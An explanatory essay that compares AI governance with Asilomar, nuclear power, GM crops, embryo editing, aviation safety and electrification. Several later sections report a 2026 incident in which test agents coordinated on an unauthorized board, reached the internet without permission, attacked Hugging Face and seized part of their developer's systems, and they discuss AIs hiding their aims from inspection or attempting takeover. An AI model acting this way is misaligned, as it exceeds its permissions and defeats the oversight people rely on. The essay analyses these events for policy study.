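The most frequently cited case began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer worked out a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria that many laboratories could soon use.

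In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows scientists complied.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Most were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Watson and some others wanted no new rules. On the last evening, the lawyers got the participants' attention by explaining who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill. The participants agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too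 weak to survive outside a test tube. They still ruled out a few experiments, including work with the most dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, the level used for deadly viruses. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants.

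That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for this work. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. The board heard evidence for months, then allowed the research with safeguards much like those from Asilomar. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that now fill the city. The rules may have helped, but so did Harvard and MIT, and the industry also flourished around San Francisco.

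The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Specialists who met in 1977 had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists also put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

### Three readings of Asilomar

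Admirers consider this a model of responsible self-regulation because scientists spotted a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped, and eased the rules as evidence came in. *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) presents it as the solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. That problem was fairly easy for the biologists because there were few of them, many depended on the same funders, and a delay of some months did them little harm. Berg wrote in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s mostly worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies.

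Other people think the biologists raised an alarm over a small risk. Watson came to regret signing the letter. Researchers have since done millions of such experiments, and nobody has traced an outbreak to one. The precautions also hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because the rules required P4 containment. It lost the race to the California company Genentech, which built its insulin gene chemically and so avoided those restrictions. Still, nobody in 1974 had done the mouse experiment. The moratorium looks reasonable as a way to allow time for such tests, and the criticism applies better to how long the strictest rules lasted.

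A third group objects to what the meeting left out. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda so that participants could concentrate on laboratory safety. Scholars including Sheila Jasanoff and J. Benjamin Hurlbut argue that by doing so, the scientists defined the problem as one they were the right people to solve. The omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret program to make deadlier germs with the new methods. The program continued after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect in March 1975. The Cambridge board is sometimes held up as the democratic alternative, but the city had also asked it about safety, so it did not address the omitted topics either.

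All three accounts could be right. The scientists handled laboratory accidents responsibly, the danger of such accidents turned out to be small, and the worst use of the technology was happening where no guideline applied.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and executives to the same conference center. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of those who voted. Unlike the biologists, they addressed ethics and weapons. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all signed. But nobody agreed to stop doing anything, and no agency was prepared to withdraw funding from a company that ignored the principles. When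 the institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models, thousands of people signed, but development continued.

About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. This time the program covered biological weapons, as well as AI in biology and the risks of mirror life. Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, so immune systems, antibiotics and predators might not stop them. Two months earlier, scientists, including some of the field's pioneers, had urged in *Science* that nobody create such organisms.

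Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons why that appeal has worked so far:

- The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work.
- The researchers were few enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to abandon their own projects.

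AI meets none of the five conditions, and the column concludes that the precedent is admirable but can't be followed. The column goes too far in saying that the effort would have failed without all five, since a single success can't show which conditions were necessary. The recombinant DNA moratorium held even though Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during it, in November 1974. The column also omits one reason mirror life is an easy case: nobody is close to making a mirror bacterium, so nobody has yet had to give one up.

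### The price of caution: nuclear power

Critics of Asilomar complain that it delayed research by a few years. Critics of nuclear policy argue that excessive caution has killed people, because the coal and gas plants used in place of nuclear power pollute the air.

According to AI Impacts, the cost of nuclear reactors at first fell by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. Around 1970, public opposition and new rules began to raise costs. Companies then built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the technology stayed expensive. The group says safety oversight made American plants ten times as costly to build.

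The largest estimate of the harm comes from Peter Lang, who calculated in 2017 what would have happened if the early trends had continued. He found that nuclear power would cost about a tenth as much as it does and would have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. His scenario is very optimistic, because it extends a few good years across half a century and assumes that no accidents, shortages of skilled workers or fall in demand would have interrupted the trend.

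Estimates for particular decisions are smaller and more certain. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Germany closed its older reactors for what was meant to be three months. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites this as a warning because the moratorium became part of a permanent phase-out. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues compared the German power system with a simulated one that kept its reactors and estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from burning more coal.

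Defenders of the rules reply that the rules may be the reason for nuclear power's good safety record. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl, but most of the world's reactors ran under strict supervision. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment building, the thick shell that Western regulators required. When part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the shell kept in nearly all the radioactive material. This is strong evidence for requiring containment buildings but much weaker evidence for the rules as a whole. France, which has its own regulators, built reactors far more cheaply than the United States did and has not had a disaster.

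It is also unclear how much of the cost is due to safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, and some resulted from bad management, so the figure of ten probably overstates the effect of regulation.

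### Genetically modified crops

Plant scientists reported the first version of golden rice in 2000. They had given it genes for making beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The Philippines did not approve the rice for farming until 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024.

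Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million life-years, through early death and disability, because Golden Rice was delayed by a decade. They assumed that the rice could have been in use at the start of that decade. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed this in 2016, arguing that activists were not the main cause of the delay because the rice wasn't ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a later one yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials. Breeders might have solved these problems faster if they had needed fewer permits and protesters had not torn up a Philippine trial plot in 2013. But nobody has separated the effects of caution from those of the technical problems well enough to say how many life-years were lost to caution.

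The safety record is good here too. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2016 and found no evidence that approved genetically modified foods were riskier to eat than other foods. Testing may have contributed to this record. In the 1990s, the seed company Pioneer added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious, but dropped the beans when tests showed they would set off nut allergies. This case supports testing new foods for allergens, but it does little to justify a twenty-year wait for a food modified to supply a vitamin.

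Genetically modified crops also show that one region can hold back a technology while another adopts it. European farmers grow almost none, while American farmers plant them on more than 90 percent of their corn and soybean land. Europe's caution has mainly meant smaller harvests than it could have had. A country that gave up advanced AI while others went ahead would fear losing much more.

### Cloned and edited babies

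Restraint has lasted longest with human reproduction. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Scientists have been able to make heritable changes to human embryos' genes since about 2015. According to a 2020 count, about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo. Grace considers this a notable case because many countries became similarly cautious without negotiating an agreement.

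The known exception is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who revealed in November 2018 that two girls had been born from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Disgust is only one of several reasons the restraint has lasted. Few people have much to gain, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The procedures are also unreliable. Dolly, the cloned sheep, was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Governments can also revoke the licenses that doctors and fertility clinics need. Grace suggests that genetic improvement would make a country more competitive, but few politicians plan far enough ahead to wait twenty years for the first improved citizens to grow up.

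Investors are beginning to test the norm. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, and Altman was among its reported backers. If the ban survives pressure from several well-funded companies, it will be better evidence about AI than it is now.

The restraint on editing human embryos may still be a poor guide to AI, because when one scientist broke the rule, the harm was limited to three children and their families. AI Impacts makes a similar point about nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so building fewer reduces the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that almost everyone obeyed would not be enough.

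### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Companies would keep training models, but more slowly. This is compatible with the January essay, since even an inevitable technology can be delayed.

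Ruwitch (2026) reports in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed. President Trump did not, because he wants to keep the American lead over China. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, the physicist Oh writes that Beijing denounced the idea as a Cold War-style attempt to preserve American dominance. Oh cites Asilomar and nuclear arms control as signs that humanity can manage such dangers.

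Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* accepts that the 1975 Asilomar conference worked but doubts that it applies to AI, because scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Anthropic and OpenAI are commercial rivals, and both are preparing to sell shares to the public. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a way to pause AI training worldwide, also argues that voluntary measures will fail because companies and countries gain so much by breaking them. Asilomar supports enforcement a little more than either suggests, since the biologists' voluntary agreement lasted only until the NIH could attach rules to its grants.

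Critics of Amodei also revive the complaint that the experts at Asilomar set their own agenda. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the appeal but argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones judging its risks. The Cambridge board appeals to people with this worry, but its members could inspect a plan for one laboratory in their own city, whereas a slowdown in AI has to cover companies in several countries.

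The concern raised by the nuclear and golden rice cases, that holding back a technology can do harm, also applies to AI. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discuss how an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Amodei has reason to take that seriously. He has predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If the prediction is right, a delay of a year or two would lead to many deaths, and the victims would be as hard to identify as those harmed by smoke from German coal plants. The case for delay is that extinction would be far worse, so whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much a year or two would reduce that risk.

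A pause may also become harder to keep as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal under which the United States and China would stop advancing AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work in 2039 would need less time to pull ahead than one that cheated in 2035, and its rival would have less time to respond. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 did not face this problem, because no resource was growing in a way that would have helped a cheater pull ahead.

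Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Today's models are good enough to learn from, and Amodei wants to use the extra time to study them. But someone would have to decide when that work was done. The NIH could relax its rules after scientists fed altered bacteria to mice and the mice stayed well. AI researchers have no comparable test for when it is safe to speed up again.

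## Can AI be made safe as aircraft were, by learning from accidents?

Most technologies became safer without anyone pausing them, because engineers fixed what had gone wrong after people got hurt. Commercial flying is the most impressive example, and optimists expect AI to become safer in a similar way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply that this method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody to learn from it.

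### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the improvement in a 2024 study, *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, by comparing deaths on commercial flights worldwide with the number of times passengers boarded. MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, gives their figures:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
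| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, which halves it every decade. The study measures the trend but doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. Barnett suggests the decline came from a combination of better equipment (such as collision-avoidance systems), extensive training, and the work of government agencies.

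One of those agencies is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress 2025*). Its investigators determine the probable cause and recommend changes, but they don't punish anyone. They also try to look beyond the pilot's mistake. Homendy (2026), who chairs the board, said that human error in a complex system "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". During the Second World War, for example, pilots of American B-17 bombers kept retracting the wheels after landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the wheels and the wing flaps looked the same and were next to each other.

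Aviation agencies also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. In late 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA's. A few weeks later, in December, a TWA jet descended too early on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has therefore collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers, removed the names and passed on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

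Two other safeguards work before anything goes wrong. The first is certification, which requires a manufacturer to show regulators that a design meets their standards before it carries passengers. Engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one. The second is redundancy. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours, provided their failures are independent. In 1989, debris from one engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United DC-10. Developers who use one AI model to check another have the same problem if both models learned the same faults in training.

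Safe aircraft designs can't explain all of aviation's safety record. From 2018 to 2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, though some of the gap may come from older aircraft and poorer airports.

### Two lessons from the 737 MAX

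Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Admirers of aviation safety can point out that regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of the second crash. Investigators found the cause, and Boeing made the software compare two sensors and limited how hard it could push the nose down. American airlines couldn't fly passengers on the plane for 20 months. Both crashes happened in 2018–2022, which was still the safest period in Barnett's figures.

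The case also shows the risk of letting a company check its own work. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and FAA staff did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become during development. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

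The warning applies to AI more readily than the reassurance does. AI companies do most of the testing of their own models, as Boeing did, but the MAX's recovery depended on regulators who could ground every plane and decide when it was fit to fly again. American officials have had to improvise such powers for AI. FedScoop mentions in *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* that the Trump administration used export controls to hold back two Anthropic models over security concerns.

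### The case for trial and correction

Several alignment researchers expect developers to learn from small failures before they face large ones. Commenters on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 essay by Yudkowsky, collected some of their statements. Paul Christiano expects experiments to show a lot about what works, as they do in ordinary research and development. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers several chances to correct them. Joe Carlsmith says developers can learn from any failure that doesn't kill everyone, including a failed attempt by an AI to take over.

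This argument depends on AI failing in ways that people can survive, notice and understand, not on AI resembling aircraft in its parts or purpose.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, deny that the most important failure will be of this kind. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes how they divide the problem into "Before" and "After". The argument goes roughly as follows:

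1. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, because afterward it could resist correction.
2. All their experiments must therefore use weaker AIs.
3. A weaker AI is in a different situation. It may behave well because it can tell that a takeover would fail, so its good behavior says little about what it would do if it could succeed.
4. If the alignment doesn't last once the AI becomes powerful enough, nobody gets to try again.

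Yudkowsky compares the third step to trusting someone with a billion dollars because they were honest with ten.

The book makes three engineering comparisons. The first is with space probes, which engineers can't retrieve after launch. Yudkowsky's essay describes how NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the probe in a vacuum chamber but could not reproduce those months of weightlessness. Engineers had planned for mistakes on the Viking 1 Mars lander by letting it receive new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so they could not send another.

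Nuclear reactors show how fast a process can get out of control. A reactor runs steadily when each fission causes, on average, one more. Engineers can manage small increases because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear after a delay, often of several seconds. If the average rises more than about 0.65 percent above one, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can surge in a fraction of a second.

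The comparison with computer security concerns rare cases. A program that works for millions of ordinary users can still be insecure, because an attacker will search for an unusual input that breaks it. Likewise, a safeguard that holds in ordinary tests might fail against a superintelligence looking for a way around it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these comparisons have limits. In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that if one nuclear plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it. The reactor comparison therefore supports their claim that AI is difficult to control, but not their claim that there will be only one attempt.

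### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that the first critical attempt has to succeed with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful before it. Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. He argues that France learned a great deal from the First World War, but not enough, and that some of what it learned was wrong. France used those lessons to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. In 1940 Germany attacked through a forest that French commanders had expected to slow an army down for longer, and France fell.

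This is a good answer to Christiano's wording, but it turns the dispute into one about how much developers can learn from weaker AIs. One commenter objects that the essay gives no way to estimate this. The stories show that a project can fail despite testing, experience and good science, but they don't show that this usually happens. Another commenter notes that Germany's invasion succeeded, though Germany also had only one attempt.

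The lesson also depends on which stories are chosen. Viking 1 landed safely on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and its mission, planned for 90 days, lasted six years before the bad update ended it. In 2024 engineers repaired Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometers away, by moving some of its software out of a damaged memory chip. Someone could use these cases to argue that careful people often succeed at the first attempt and can fix a great deal from a distance.

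Yudkowsky replies that NASA's engineers understood the physics of their probes, whereas AI developers resemble alchemists, who had recipes that worked but little idea why. That difference supports his position. It also means that the argument depends less on the space probes than on the claim that developers don't understand their models, which one can check without the analogy.

### When small failures help

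Whether developers can make AI safe by learning from failures depends on whether small failures happen before large ones, whether the small ones resemble the large ones, and whether anyone makes the people in charge act on the small ones.

Aviation has usually met the first two conditions, but not always the third. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 85 times in just over three years before the collision. Homendy said the system had drifted into danger without meaningful intervention, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026). The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its advice. It made 50 recommendations after the collision, and an NTSB statement from March 2026 describes a bill that would require federal agencies to act.

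Chernobyl fits this pattern better than it fits the idea of a single attempt. Tests in 1983 at a Lithuanian reactor of the same type had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase power, an effect that contributed to the explosion three years later. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay adds that at least two people had described in classified reports how such a reactor could explode. Officials considered the repair too expensive and told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, but the control room didn't display the number they needed to do so.

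The first two conditions are more doubtful for AI. Unlike a faulty sensor, an AI might behave better while it is being inspected. If it hides its aims until it is strong enough to achieve them, small failures won't come first. Developers who fix the failures they notice could also end up with systems that hide the rest. A commenter on *A non-review* points out that an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway, because a stronger rival might soon replace it. A failed attempt would warn people, but an AI with a 95 percent chance would probably succeed.

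Aviation also has far more data. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, enough to measure very small risks. If each release of a powerful AI model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 300 releases in a row going well would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Developers would therefore need roughly 300 safe releases of equally dangerous models to be 95 percent confident that the risk per release was below 1 percent. Each new model also differs from the last, so the safety record of earlier models may not apply to it.

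### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the closest equivalent AI has had to an air accident. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them planned the break-in together on an unauthorized message board, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

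Small failures came before the attack. In May the research organization METR described 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had more specific warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. These warnings closely resembled the attack, but nobody was required to act on them.

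The investigation afterward partly followed the aviation model. In August, OpenAI published a technical report in which it examined its own training methods as well as the agents' behavior. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways their designers hadn't intended. Homendy wants investigators to look for this kind of cause, and other developers can use the finding.

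But OpenAI decided who could investigate and what they could see, terms that an air accident investigator would not accept from Boeing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report covers events only up to July 13, so it leaves out July 19, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Commenters on the LessWrong version complained that the investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. The investigators also used another OpenAI model to help read the records, and found that it sometimes made the agents' conduct sound more innocent than it was.

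OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and added monitoring and other controls that increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20 percent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it also wrote that it had paused the riskiest kinds of research runs immediately after the incident. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI chose them itself and could loosen them without a regulator's approval.

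People disagree about the lesson of the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real danger is self-serving hype, which leads regulators to the wrong fixes. The detailed reports, which came out four weeks after Klonick wrote, make it harder to dismiss what the agents did, though hype could still produce bad laws. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing hacking laws may be enough if the authorities enforce and adapt them, according to Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026). Those laws can punish intruders, but the main American one applies to people who break in intentionally, and a trial is a slow way to find out why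 a safeguard failed.

The attack is also ambiguous evidence in the argument between Yudkowsky and the optimists. Agents misbehaved in ways that people could detect while the damage was still limited, as Marks had expected. But nobody can tell from the agents that got caught how many others would wait for a better opportunity. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that warnings are unlikely to be clear.

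### Who has to report an AI accident?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier AI to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

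California's definition might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. Neither happened in that attack. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met each of these conditions. Aviation agencies, by contrast, collect reports of minor mistakes because they don't know in advance which ones will matter.

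Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think reporting duties are not enough, since a company can report an incident without letting anyone examine it. Their article, which Common Dreams summarizes in *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), proposes a federal body like the NTSB that could demand documents and testimony. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls for rules on the experiments themselves, because the models that caused the trouble in 2026 had not been released to the public. It cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An increase in reports can result from closer scrutiny as well as from more incidents.

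Reporting without blame may be harder to copy. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). A company that expects lawsuits has reason to write down less. American law partly solves this problem for aviation by barring lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, while letting victims sue on other evidence. Full immunity for AI companies would be hard to justify, because a company that rushes a test may put mainly other people at risk, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake is also in danger. Protecting employees who report problems makes more sense.

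### Social media and rules that came too late

Incident reports work best for sudden failures, but any harm from social media built up gradually. People who want early rules for AI often cite that example. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, more than 21 years after Facebook began.

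Whether those rules came too late depends on how much harm there was to prevent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more. Experiments offer only limited help. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in their well-being, but this is weak evidence about children who grow up with social media, or about what happens when a whole school stops using it at once. By the time researchers began studying these questions seriously, few teenagers who had never used social media were left to serve as a comparison.

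## Is AI like electricity and the steam engine?

People who compare AI with electricity or steam are mostly asking how quickly AI will change the economy and what will happen to workers. Electricity and steam are general-purpose technologies. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg observed that such technologies keep improving for a long time, and that users have to invent other things to get the full benefit. Electric motors, for example, are most useful in factories designed for them. The need for further inventions can delay the gains by decades, and people disagree about whether AI will take as long.

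### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Commercial power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, according to the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent.

David attributes the delay to how steam factories worked. One large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion to each machine. History News Network describes factories stacked on many floors around the engine, with every belt running at the same speed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and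 ChatGPT*, factories did not start to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor, until the 1920s. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter and cheaper building, and could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, so replacing them was rarely profitable, and few architects or engineers knew how to design for electric power. Growing industries switched first because they needed new buildings anyway. The eventual gains were large. David attributes about half of the speedup in American manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

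David wrote about factories to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, or electric generators. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, which seemed to prove him right, but it slowed again about ten years later. In an earlier version of the argument, David (1989) warned that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

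Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) notes. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small to have much effect on the whole economy.

Not every cause of the delay applies to AI. A law firm that wants to use AI doesn't need a new office, because the software runs on the computers it already has. But the firm still has to decide which tasks to hand over, who checks the results and who is liable for mistakes. David doesn't say how much of the forty years was due to old buildings and how much to learning, so the history can't show how much faster AI might spread without having to replace old buildings.

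### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use cases like these to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They divide the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products on them, people begin using the products, and organizations, professions and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is the slowest.

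Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of figures that seem to show rapid adoption. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three years. They object that the comparison does not account for how many hours people spend using each, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer.

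Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI does harm mainly through how people use it, and its use spreads slowly, governments will have many chances to respond. They therefore favor *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, for example by fixing vulnerable software and collecting reports of accidents. They oppose drastic controls on who may build powerful models because they think such controls would be hard to enforce and would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone.

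*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before any customer had used them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with a route to the internet is already deployed. That would be reasonable, but it would mean that the decades hospitals and law firms need to adapt to AI offer no protection against an accident at an AI company.

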